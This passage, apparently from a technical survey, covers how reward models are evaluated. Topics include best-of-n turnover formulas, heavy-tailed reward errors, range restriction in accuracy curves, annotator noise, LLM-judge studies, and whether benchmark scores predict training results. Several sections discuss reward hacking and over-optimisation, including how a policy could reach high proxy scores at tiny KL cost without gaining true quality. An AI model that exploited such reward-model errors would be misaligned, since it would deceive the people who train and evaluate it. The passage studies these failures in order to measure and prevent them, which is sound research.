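| Worse | Approaches 100% | Falls, then rises | Lower mean, wider spread |
| Better | Approaches 0% | Rises, then falls | Higher mean, narrower spread |
| Worse | Approaches 0% | Falls throughout | Lower mean, narrower spread |

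In the third row, a short test would look encouraging even though heavy sampling eventually fails. Yano and colleagues estimate when the change comes. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n) when n is large. Setting this equal for correct answers (c) and incorrect ones (w) gives the turnover point:

$$n^{*} = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2\,(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

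Suppose correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The exponent is 1/(2 × 0.25) = 2, so n* is e², or about 7. If half of all answers are correct, the actual success rates are as follows.

| Samples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (%) | 50 | 61 | 65 | 61 | 50 | 21 |

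The true peak is at about five samples. Yano and colleagues point out that the formula gives only the approximate scale. It also leaves out the share of answers that are correct, and if that share is one tenth, the peak is at about seven samples. The curve has this shape because g, the share of correct answers at each score percentile, rises to 69 percent at the 84th percentile and then falls to 37 percent at the 99.7th.

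The turnover point is extremely sensitive to the standard deviations. If the incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 1.5, n* rises from 7 to about 3,000. If they have a standard deviation of 1.1, n* exceeds 10²¹, so no one would ever observe the decline.

To test the theory on real scores, Yano and colleagues used an existing collection of math and programming responses, with 10,000 for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. They scored the responses with six reward models that rank highly on RewardBench 2. The table shows their figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to MATH, a set of competition problems. The last column shows the result of applying the turnover formula to those figures.

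| Reward model | Mean, correct | Mean, incorrect | Variance, correct | Variance, incorrect | Implied turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO-Llama3.1-8B | −2.1 | −3.2 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.07 | −1.0 | 0.87 | 1.8 | 13 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 6.1 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 8.1 | 70 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 8.3 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 12 | 25,000 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 11 | 53 | 74 | Over 1 million |
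| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-4B | 17 | 11 | 35 | 22 | None |

All six reward models give correct answers higher scores on average, and five give incorrect answers more widely spread scores. The implied turnovers are only rough because the formula applies to one problem at a time, and these figures summarise many problems. Rounding alone could put the turnover for Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B anywhere from about 5,000 to 200,000 samples, since its variance of 12 could be between 11.5 and 12.5.

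In 71 percent of individual cases, correct answers had the higher mean and incorrect ones the larger variance, a combination that should eventually make more sampling harmful. Yet average success was still rising at 8,192 samples for each of the four reward models with tabulated results. With Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, average success rose from 33 percent at 32 samples to 39 percent at 8,192, but success on the problems that the researchers classed as reward hacking fell from 16 percent to 5 percent over the same range. Average success can therefore rise even when more sampling sharply reduces success on some problems, although a decline is expected in this group because its problems were chosen for showing one.

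The normal distribution also fits many real scores poorly. Yano and colleagues applied the Anderson-Darling test, which checks whether data are consistent with a given distribution, to scores for Pythia-12B's answers to MATH. For RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, the normal distribution passed the test in 47 percent of cases for correct answers and 5 percent for incorrect ones. A skewed distribution with adjustable tails passed in 81 percent of cases for correct answers.

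Skewness matters here because only high-scoring responses can be selected. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all six reward models' scores for incorrect answers were skewed towards low values. A few very low scores increase the variance, and because the normal formula assumes symmetry, a larger variance implies equally extreme high scores. The formula may then predict a decline that never happens or happens much later than predicted. This could partly explain why so many cases meet the condition for harm while the averages keep rising.

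Even so, a rough estimate can be useful for deciding when to stop. Yano and colleagues fitted two normal distributions to the unlabelled scores for a problem, treated the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stopped sampling at the estimated turnover. With 8,192 samples planned, this reduced the number drawn by 21 to 32 percent across the four reward models and changed average success by less than one percentage point. It only partly protected the vulnerable problems, where success for Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B was 9 percent with early stopping and 5 percent without. The method also depends on correct answers scoring higher on average, which was true in 89 percent of cases.

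### Errors with heavy tails

Answers to open-ended prompts don't divide neatly into correct and incorrect. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) instead treat the score as true quality plus an error, and study what happens when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

One of their theorems concerns selection above a rising score threshold, which is the top-fraction curve as q approaches zero. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the selected responses returns to the population average as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high score is then almost always due to a huge error, which carries no information about quality. The selection curve can rise at first, but it falls back toward the level of random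 choice as selection becomes stricter.

If the errors are independent and their tails are light enough, average quality rises without limit as the threshold rises, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. The constant-noise model is an example.

Heavy tails also weaken the KL penalty used in reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting model's scores have a heavy tail, other models can achieve arbitrarily high average scores at arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A model that produces scores above 1,000 in 1 percent of its responses, and otherwise behaves normally, has an average score about 15 points higher and a KL divergence of 0.15. If it instead produces scores above 100,000 in 0.01 percent of its responses, the gain in score is the same, but the divergence is only 0.002. The penalty for this change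 is tiny, and true quality may not have improved at all. The theorem shows that such models exist, but training may not find them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more often produces other models.

They looked for heavy tails in two reward models of the time. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were approximately normal, as were a smaller Pythia-based model's scores for random strings of text. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched directly for text that Starling would score highly. The best result scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A model that produced it in 1 percent of responses would raise the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13, which is a very small gain for that much divergence.

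These results are evidence against heavy tails only within the range the researchers could search. They also describe scores, whereas the theorems about quality concern errors. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error, but it doesn't establish that the error is independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't independent. They offer this dependence as the likely reason Gao and colleagues saw quality fall in the gold-model experiments.

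An error can depend on quality in ways that are hard to notice. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a standard normal distribution. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 are scored with a random error that has a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses are scored without error. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of quality. But the highest scores come almost entirely from responses between −1 and 1 that received large positive errors, so the average quality under strict selection can't exceed 1, whereas selecting by true quality would raise it without limit. As in the normal case of Yano and colleagues, the group with the most widely spread scores dominates the top of the ranking.

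A heavy tail in the scores is not always harmful, either. Yano and colleagues show that best-of-n keeps improving if the heavy tail belongs mainly to the correct answers. Evaluators therefore need reference ratings of the highest-scoring responses, because they can't determine from the shape of the score distribution whether g rises or falls near its upper end. If they extend the curve past the largest rated sample, they should state which tail they assume.

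## Telling a failing model from a harder comparison

A band accuracy curve can fall at the top even when the reward model judges good responses as well as it judges others. Two responses from the same narrow band are similar in quality, so any imperfect judge will often put them in the wrong order. Statisticians call this effect range restriction, and it lowers accuracy in every narrow band. To conclude that the model judges good responses badly, an evaluator has to show that accuracy fell further than range restriction predicts.

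### The dispute over summarisation metrics

Text summarisation researchers had this argument in 2019 and 2020. Their automatic metrics score a machine-written summary by comparing it with one written by a person. Maxime Peyrard (2019) tested whether different metrics rank summaries of the same document in the same order. The rankings agreed well across all summaries but much less across the high-scoring ones, and he concluded that rankings of good summaries strongly disagree.

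Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the test with six metrics and about 400 to 500 summaries of each document. They divided each document's range of average scores into three parts of equal width. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of summaries that two metrics order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways. A τ of 0.40 therefore means the metrics agree on 70 percent of pairs. The table averages the published figures over all 15 pairs of metrics, for two collections of news articles.

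| Summaries compared | TAC | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Middle and top thirds | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Top third | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Middle third | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Bottom third | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The first three rows show the decline that Peyrard reported, but the range of scores they cover also narrows as quality rises. Among the three equal-width thirds, agreement is highest in the top third on TAC and in the middle third on CNN/DailyMail. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the width of the range matters much more than its position, and recommend equal-width bins for such comparisons.

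Another of Peyrard's measures has a similar flaw. It takes the summaries that at least one metric ranks above a given summary and calculates the share that every metric ranks above it. This share falls as the given summary gets better, which looks like growing disagreement, but it would fall even if the metrics were random numbers. For two unrelated metrics and a summary at quantile u on both, the share is (1 − u)/(1 + u), which is 33 percent at the median and 5 percent at the 0.9 quantile.

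The figures in the table are probably somewhat too high, because Bhandari and colleagues averaged only statistically significant correlations. Two metrics can also agree because they share a bias, so agreement doesn't establish accuracy. The paper's result removes Peyrard's evidence that metrics have a special problem with good summaries, but showing that metrics score good summaries as accurately as poor ones would require human judgements.

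### How far accuracy falls without any failure

The constant-noise model, in which the reward model's errors are equally large at every quality level, shows how much accuracy range restriction can remove. If two responses differ in true quality by g standard deviations, the chance that the reward model orders them correctly is

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Accuracy is 57 percent for a gap of 0.25, 76 percent for a gap of 1 and 92 percent for a gap of 2. It depends only on the gap, so two excellent responses are as easy to order as two terrible ones that are equally far apart.

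The average gap in quality is 1.13 for random pairs and 0.44 for pairs within the top tenth. Accuracy falls from 75 percent to about 61.5 percent, and the correlation between score and quality falls from 0.71 to 0.38. By symmetry, the figures for the bottom tenth are the same. The table also includes a less accurate and a more accurate reward model, each with its own constant level of noise.

| All pairs (%) | Top or bottom tenth (%) | Tenth just above the median (%) |
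|---|---|---|
| 65 | 56.1 | 51.2 |
| 75 | 61.5 | 52.4 |
| 85 | 69.9 | 54.6 |

Accuracy is lowest near the median because normally distributed responses are closest together in quality there. The tenth just above the median spans only a quarter of a standard deviation, while the top tenth has no upper limit. So a reward model that is equally good at all quality levels has a U-shaped curve when each band holds the same share of responses. Comparing the top band with the middle one would make this model look unusually good at judging excellent responses. A flat curve would be worrying because it would mean the model's errors are larger at the extremes.

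Range restriction pulls accuracy towards 50 percent but never below it. If a reward model reliably scores below 50 percent in a band, with ties given half credit, either the model or the labels must have systematic errors there.

### Three explanations for one falling curve

Bai and colleagues found that their preference model's accuracy fell as they raised the score threshold for both responses, and they offered three explanations. Telling sophisticated responses apart may require more capability. Excellent responses are rare, so the model had few to learn from. Two high-scoring responses also tend to have similar scores, which makes them harder to tell apart than two random ones.

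The last explanation is range restriction, which could account for a large fall in accuracy by itself. In the constant-noise model, accuracy is 75 percent for all pairs, 67 percent when both responses are above the median, 63 percent in the top fifth and 61.5 percent in the top tenth. These figures are the same whether the evaluator ranks responses by true quality or by the model's score. Only a steeper fall would require one of the other explanations. Bai and colleagues didn't separate the three effects.

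The same question arises for the four-point drop in accuracy between their first two stages of data collection, since most second-stage responses came from best-of-n sampling. This sampling raises the average quality and narrows its spread. If one constant-noise reward model selects the best of 16 responses and another with independent errors compares the selected responses, the second model's accuracy is about 72 percent instead of 75. Much of the drop could therefore come from the narrower spread.

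The three explanations lead to different predictions. If range restriction is responsible, the fall in accuracy should disappear when the evaluator compares pairs with equal quality gaps. If the model had too few excellent responses to learn from, training on more of them should raise accuracy at the top even for pairs with the same gap. If the distinctions require more capability, a larger model should improve most at the top.

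### Comparing like with like

The quickest check is to compare accuracy in the top and bottom bands. Both contain the same share of responses, so if quality is distributed symmetrically, range restriction lowers accuracy equally in both. A clear difference in accuracy then suggests a problem with the model or the labels.

Real quality is often lopsided, however. Suppose most responses are close to a ceiling and a long tail is much worse, following an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The same constant noise as before then gives 71 percent accuracy in the bottom fifth and 52 percent in the top fifth. The 19-point difference comes entirely from responses crowding near the ceiling, as could plausibly happen when a strong language model answers easy prompts.

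Matching pairs by quality gap avoids this problem. The evaluator selects pairs from the top and bottom bands whose responses differ by, say, half a standard deviation. If the model's noise is constant, its accuracy should be 64 percent in both bands. If accuracy is 64 percent in the bottom band but 54 percent in the top, range restriction can't explain the difference. The ratings used to measure the gaps, like those used to set the bands, should be separate from the labels that decide which response is better.

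Gap matching also assumes that equal differences in rating mean equal differences in quality. On a five-point scale, the difference in quality between 1 and 2 may be much larger than between 4 and 5. The evaluator can instead match pairs by the share of annotators who prefer the better response. If eight out of ten people agree on the better response in each of two pairs, the pairs are about equally difficult for people, whatever their ratings.

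When there are too few pairs to match, the evaluator can plot a baseline next to the measured curve. To compute the baseline, they estimate one noise level from all pairs, use it to predict accuracy for each pair's quality gap, and average the predictions within each band. Because the gaps come from the actual data, the baseline accounts for a ceiling or a long tail. The distance between the measured curve and the baseline is the evidence about the model, but small distances mean little because the baseline depends on the rating scale and the estimated noise level.

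Comparing reward models on the same pairs holds difficulty constant, but range restriction still shrinks the differences between them. In the table above, the models with 75 and 85 percent overall accuracy are 10 points apart on all pairs, 8 in the top tenth and 2 just above the median. A smaller lead near the median therefore doesn't mean that the better model has lost its advantage. But if the model that is better overall is worse in the top band, by more than chance would allow, range restriction can't be the cause, because with constant noise the more accurate model leads in every band.

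### When the labels are harder too

Responses that are hard for a reward model to order are often hard for people to order, so the labels may also get worse at the top. If the reward model's true accuracy is a and annotators mark the wrong response as better in a share f of pairs, independently of the model's errors, the measured accuracy is

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)f = f + a(1-2f)$$

If a reward model's true accuracy is 75 percent and 20 percent of the labels are reversed, its measured accuracy is 65 percent. The model matches the label on the 60 percent of pairs where both are right and the 5 percent where both are wrong.

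Measured accuracy can slope even when true accuracy is flat if annotators' error rates differ between bands. Suppose true accuracy is 75 percent in every band, but annotators reverse 10 percent of the labels in the bottom band and 30 percent in the top band. Measured accuracy is then 70 percent in the bottom band and 60 percent in the top band.

Agreement between annotators gives a way to estimate f. If two annotators make independent errors at the same rate, the share of pairs on which they agree, A, satisfies

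$$1 - 2f = \sqrt{2A - 1}$$

The 63 percent agreement on Anthropic-HH implies that each annotator is wrong on about 24 or 25 percent of pairs, so even a perfect reward model would score only about 75 percent against one person's labels. The evaluator can correct the measured accuracy by solving the earlier formula for a, but the correction also increases the standard error. With 30 percent of labels reversed, a standard error of 2.1 points becomes 5.3.

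The formula assumes that human errors are spread randomly across pairs, but people and reward models tend to misjudge the same close pairs. Suppose that annotators in the constant-noise example make errors as large as the reward model's. Two annotators would then agree on 67 percent of random pairs and 54 percent of pairs within the top tenth, and the reward model would agree with an annotator equally often. An evaluator who saw only the reward model's figures might suspect that the model was failing, but the same drop in agreement between annotators would suggest that the comparisons had become harder.

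Low human agreement can also hide a real failure. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared human labels with labels from Claude 3 Sonnet on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Five people had labelled each item. The paper measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Items | Share of items (%) | Between people | Between human and machine majorities |
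|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fewer than four agreed | 16 | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model appears to match people over all items but falls well short on the clearest ones. This is partly because a majority vote is less noisy than one person's label. Elangovan and colleagues also point out that when two people disagree about a yes-or-no question, even a random third label must agree with one of them. If annotators often disagree about pairs in the top band, a reward model could therefore guess there and still seem as consistent as they are. Evaluators should also report accuracy on the pairs in that band where the annotators were unanimous.

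Label quality doesn't always decline steadily as responses get better. Elangovan and colleagues found that people rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5 were more consistent at the two extremes. When the median rating was between 2 and 4, only about 60 percent of individual ratings matched it. But agreement that two summaries both deserve a 5 doesn't show which is better, so evaluators should measure agreement on the pairs themselves.

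### Keeping only pairs with a clear winner

The constrained concordance index counts a pair only if the raters have clearly established which item is better. Ragano, Becerra Martinez and Hines (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, a different paper with the same main title, developed it for models that predict how good people will find a sound recording or an image. Each item has an average human rating, y, with a 95 percent confidence interval that extends a distance h on either side. A pair counts if

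$$|y_a - y_b| > h_a + h_b$$

so that the two intervals don't overlap. The index is the share of these pairs that the model orders correctly. The rule is strict. When both intervals have the same width, it requires a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, compared with 2 in an ordinary significance test.

Ragano and colleagues tested two speech-quality models, PESQ and ViSQOL, on three databases. Over the full range of quality, PESQ scored between 0.93 and 0.96 on the index and ViSQOL between 0.87 and 0.91. The researchers then kept only the better or worse half of the recordings, or the best or worst quarter. The ordinary correlations changed considerably, while the index stayed close to its full-range value. An image-quality model gave similar results.

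A change of this size in the correlations is unsurprising. If two normally distributed quantities have a correlation of 0.80, the correlation falls to 0.58 within the top or bottom third and to 0.31 within the middle third.

The index is stable partly because it leaves out close pairs. This avoids penalizing a model for missing differences that people can't reliably see, but it also excludes many of the fine distinctions needed to choose among good responses. A reward model could have a high index in the top band because the few remaining pairs are easy.

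The index also depends on the number of raters. Ragano and colleagues note that on a five-point scale, a confidence interval is typically 0.5 to 0.7 points wide with 24 raters but can be more than 1.5 points wide with six. Two items must differ by about one interval's width to count, so with six raters a top band from 4 to 5 would contain no usable pairs. With more raters, closer pairs qualify, so the index may fall even though the model hasn't changed. Evaluators should report how many pairs remain in each band and the average gap between the items in a pair.

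### Evidence from language-model judges

Range restriction has come up repeatedly in recent studies of language models as judges. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten claims. He constructed the answers, so he knew which claims each contained. The judge got 4.72 percent of its verdicts wrong.

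Zhu then calculated the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, a statistic from educational testing that measures how consistently the items on a test rank the test-takers. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A judge that never erred would therefore have received nearly the same coefficient, so 0.52 can't be read as a measure of this judge's reliability. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72 percent, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. A judge with twice the error rate could also get almost the same coefficient if the answers varied more in quality.

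Zhu recommends reporting, beside any such coefficient, the value it would take if the verdicts were error-free. This doesn't apply directly to a band accuracy curve, because an error-free scorer orders every pair correctly in every band. The closest equivalent is the constant-noise baseline, which shows the result for a scorer with known, uniform errors. Zhu's real data cover one judge and 13 questions, but the simulations are enough to support the main point.

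*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) reports human ratings of 152 natural conversations and 57 deliberately degraded clips. For audio clarity, the rank correlation on the full set was 0.47 between human raters and 0.25 between the judge and people. Without the degraded clips, these figures fell to 0.07 and 0.04. The judge's low correlation on natural conversations is therefore weak evidence against it, because the human raters barely agreed with each other on those conversations either.

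Widening the range can raise the correlation. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people rated 300 samples of model behaviour chosen to cover low, middle and high judge scores. For guardedness, the correlation between human and judge ratings was 0.78 when the judge's scores came from the same 300 samples and 0.63 when they came from all 2,500. Using the same samples for both sets of ratings may also have raised the correlation, so the wider range may not account for the whole difference.

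*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, balanced its validation sample across score bands because its natural scores cluster near the ceiling. It also warns that correlations within single bands will be low even when judges and people agree closely. A balanced sample provides enough cases at every level, but its overall correlation doesn't show how well the judge performs on the responses it normally scores.

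*Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) measured how accuracy varies with the quality gap between two texts. Experts rated creative writing from 1 to 5, and Qwen3-14B-Instruct judged which text was better in pairs with different ratings. The last column of the table below shows the accuracy predicted by a constant-noise curve fitted to the four results.

| Gap in expert rating | Pairs | Judge accuracy (%) | Constant-noise prediction (%) |
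|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 55.1 | 55 |
| 2 | 209 | 63.5 | 59 |
| 3 | 125 | 64.4 | 63 |
| 4 | 53 | 56.2 | 68 |

A gap of 4 means that experts gave one text the lowest rating and the other the highest, so these pairs should be the easiest. A real drop in accuracy there would be a failure that range restriction couldn't explain. But there are only 53 such pairs, each judged three times. If the judge always repeats its choice for a pair, the 95 percent interval for accuracy runs from 43 to 70 percent. If the three judgements are fully independent, it runs from 48 to 64 percent. Only the first interval includes the predicted 68 percent, so whether accuracy is significantly below the prediction depends on how often the judge repeats its choice.

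Zhao and colleagues describe the judge as better than chance at every gap. With repeated choices, however, the interval for a gap of 1 also includes 50 percent. The four groups contain 675 pairs in total, but the paper describes a dataset of 1,037, and it isn't clear which pairs the analysis left out. The data support the conclusion that this judge is fairly weak, but they can't establish how its accuracy changes between gaps of 3 and 4.

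Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found better agreement in the top score group, the reverse of what range restriction predicts. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* compared an ensemble of judges with participants' own ratings of 64 emotional-support conversations. The rank correlation was about 0.40 overall and 0.62 in the top group. The researchers concluded that scores based on their guidelines match people's ratings best where ranking high-quality support matters most.

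Sixty-four conversations are too few to support that conclusion. The 95 percent interval for a correlation of 0.40 in a sample of this size runs from about 0.17 to 0.59. If the top group contained a third of the conversations, the interval for its correlation of 0.62 would run from about 0.26 to 0.83, largely overlapping the first. A study would need about 175 conversations in each of the two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between correlations of 0.40 and 0.62.

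Ties weaken the result further. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 5, and many of the ratings were 5. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the overall figure of 0.40 comes from a shortcut formula that doesn't correct for ties, and that a measure with the proper correction gives only 0.15. If every participant gave the same rating, the shortcut formula would return 0.50 whatever scores the judges gave. A top group in which nearly everyone chose 5 could therefore show a correlation of around 0.5 even if the judges' scores were unrelated to the ratings.

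## Using the curve to choose or repair a reward model

Developers measure these curves to choose between reward models or to fix one they already use. For best-of-n sampling, the selection curve is enough to choose between reward models because it measures the quality of the responses users would receive. The choice is harder for reinforcement learning because only a full training run gives the same information, and such runs are expensive. Several groups have tested whether a cheaper measurement can predict how good the trained language model will be.

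### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

For Preference Proxy Evaluations, the benchmark with the best-of-K curves, Frick and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately with nine popular reward models. The language model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The response that a reward model scored highest for a prompt became the preferred one, and the response at a randomly drawn rank, the same for all nine reward models, became the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) on these pairs produced nine language models that differed only in the reward model used to rank the responses.

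Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed language models. Over six days in September 2024, its visitors cast 12,190 votes on these nine models and three existing ones. The table shows the resulting Arena scores and each reward model's average accuracy on the benchmark's pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Reward model used in training | Accuracy (%) | Arena score | 95% interval |
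|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69 | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62 | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60 | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64 | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 61 | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
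| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61 | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

The choice of reward model mattered. The best trained model scored 44 points above the worst, an expected win rate of about 56 percent against it, and four of the nine trained models did no better than the original model. Larger reward models weren't reliably better. The one with 340 billion parameters came last, and InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter version beat its 20-billion-parameter version by 31 points. Four of the researchers had also helped build the Athene models, but voters didn't know which model wrote an answer.

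The two columns of scores have a correlation of 0.60, or 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B. Accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 human votes predicted the Arena scores better than any other single measure, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. Those votes also came from Chatbot Arena, so the test and the Arena scores probably reflect similar tastes. For the same nine reward models, the older RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores.

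Frick and colleagues then asked whether a reward model's weakest categories of prompt matter more than its average. They took its scores in six categories (hard, easy, instruction following, coding, math and one called "similar") and rescaled each category's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across reward models. They then calculated quantiles of each model's six rescaled scores, from its lowest score (quantile 0) to its highest (quantile 1). Lower quantiles predicted the Arena scores better on nearly every measure. For accuracy, the correlation peaked at 0.80 at a low quantile.

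Because of the rescaling, a reward model's lowest category is the one where it falls furthest behind other reward models. Suppose it gets 70 percent of math pairs right when the average is 75 and the standard deviation is 2, and 60 percent of hard pairs right when the average is 58. Math is its weaker category, at 2.5 standard deviations below average, even though its accuracy is higher there. Frick and colleagues suggest that low quantiles predict well because a language model can exploit any subject in which its reward model is weak.

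These are quantiles over prompt categories, and each category score averages over good and bad responses, so the quantiles don't measure accuracy at different levels of response quality. Frick and colleagues did not test whether accuracy among the best responses predicts training results. That would require calculating band accuracy for the same nine reward models and comparing it with their Arena scores.

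Nine reward models are also too few to establish that low quantiles work better. The 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.29 to 0.96, and the interval for 0.77 is almost the same. The 0.80 is also the highest of many correlations the researchers calculated, which tends to inflate it. They caution that the results apply to one base model and to DPO, which learns from a fixed set of responses. Methods that keep generating new responses during training may over-optimise more and need different qualities in a reward model.

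### How the test responses change the prediction

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* describes a larger set of comparisons without human votes. The researchers trained ten reward models on the same data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each of the ten then served as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations of gold and proxy. They optimised Llama-3-8B-Instruct against each reward model and measured how much of the possible improvement the proxy achieved:

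$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here J is the average gold score, π₀ is the original language model, π is the model optimised against the proxy, and π* is the model optimised against the gold model. The researchers used best-of-n sampling and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with no KL penalty.

The table shows the rank correlation between the proxy's accuracy and this share of the gain, for test responses from different sources.

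| Source of the test responses | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's original responses | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3-8B, the model being optimised | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |

At 0.75, the relationship is fairly strong by most standards, although the paper calls it weak. Its use is limited because reward models with nearly equal accuracy often produced quite different results. Reward models that differ in size, data and base model may be even harder to compare than these ten, which differed mainly in the number of reversed labels.

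Testing on the optimised model's own responses gave the highest correlation for PPO and the lowest for best-of-n. Most of the differences are about as large as their uncertainty, so this experiment gives little reason to always test on that model's responses.

The rank of the test responses mattered more. The researchers sorted the responses to each prompt by gold score and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, the best predictor of the outcome was accuracy on pairs of a middle-ranked and a low-ranked response. For PPO, it was accuracy on pairs of a high-ranked and a middle-ranked response. The researchers attribute the difference to PPO's stronger optimisation, which moves the language model's responses further up the ranking.

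This is the closest published test of the idea that harder optimisation makes accuracy at higher quantiles more important, and the result is consistent with it. However, each pair combines responses from different parts of the ranking, so the experiment doesn't show whether accuracy within the top band predicts anything. The best-of-n pattern would also probably shift upwards with a larger n.

Other changes to the test had smaller or less consistent effects. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. With a fixed number of human comparisons, extra responses per prompt helped best-of-n slightly and PPO hardly at all. Expected calibration error had almost no correlation with the outcome (0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO).

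Matching the subject of the test to the intended use helped for best-of-n but not for PPO. Accuracy on math prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results on math, compared with at most 0.34 for accuracy in other subjects. For PPO on math, the correlation with math accuracy was only 0.15. The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompts influence each other during PPO training.

### Where higher scores stop helping

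Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models to see whether RewardBench 2 scores predict training results as well as they predict best-of-n results. They started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Tulu 3 8B DPO, trained on the same preference data as the reward models, averaged 60.3.

Reward models with low scores on RewardBench 2 gave worse results, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the language model to roughly the level of the DPO version. A developer choosing among models in that range would have gained little by picking the highest scorer.

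Part of this levelling off may come from how Malik and colleagues selected results. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint from any point in training, across several settings. Suppose the language model reaches a score of 60 with each of two reward models, then stays there with the first but falls to 50 with the second. Both would count as 60, even though a developer without a trusted measure of quality wouldn't know when to stop the second run.

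A mismatch between the reward model and the language model hurt results much more. When the reward model came from Llama Instruct and the language model from Tulu, training often brought little or no improvement, even with reward models near the top of the benchmark. Results also suffered when the prompts used to train the reward model differed from those used in PPO. Changing the KL penalty didn't remove the problem, and other benchmarks didn't predict it either. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the data and training method of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

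Two other studies found that benchmark rankings predict training results poorly. *Personalized RewardBench* reports rank correlations of 0.03 and 0.14 between two earlier benchmarks and PPO results, and 0.37 for its own. All the published rank correlations are values that six reward models could produce. If the study compared only six, even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out a rationale before giving a verdict. Accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, correlated at 0.37 with the quality of the trained language model, while a stricter score that also checks the rationale correlated at 0.95. Range restriction applies to reward models as well as to responses, and the accuracies here ranged only from 73 to 76 percent, which would weaken the 0.37 correlation. The stricter score is part of *R-Align*'s proposed method, so an independent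 test would make the 0.95 more convincing.

None of these experiments measured a band accuracy curve for each reward model and then trained a language model with that reward model. They support using benchmark scores to rule out poor reward models, but not to choose among good ones.

### Collecting comparisons from the latest model

If a reward model is inaccurate on excellent responses because its training data contained few of them, the obvious repair is to collect more. Bai and colleagues did this at Anthropic in 2022. Roughly every week, they had people compare responses from their best language model, added those comparisons to the existing data, and trained a new reward model and a new language model. Each language model had learned to produce high-scoring responses, so each round added data at the top of the score range.

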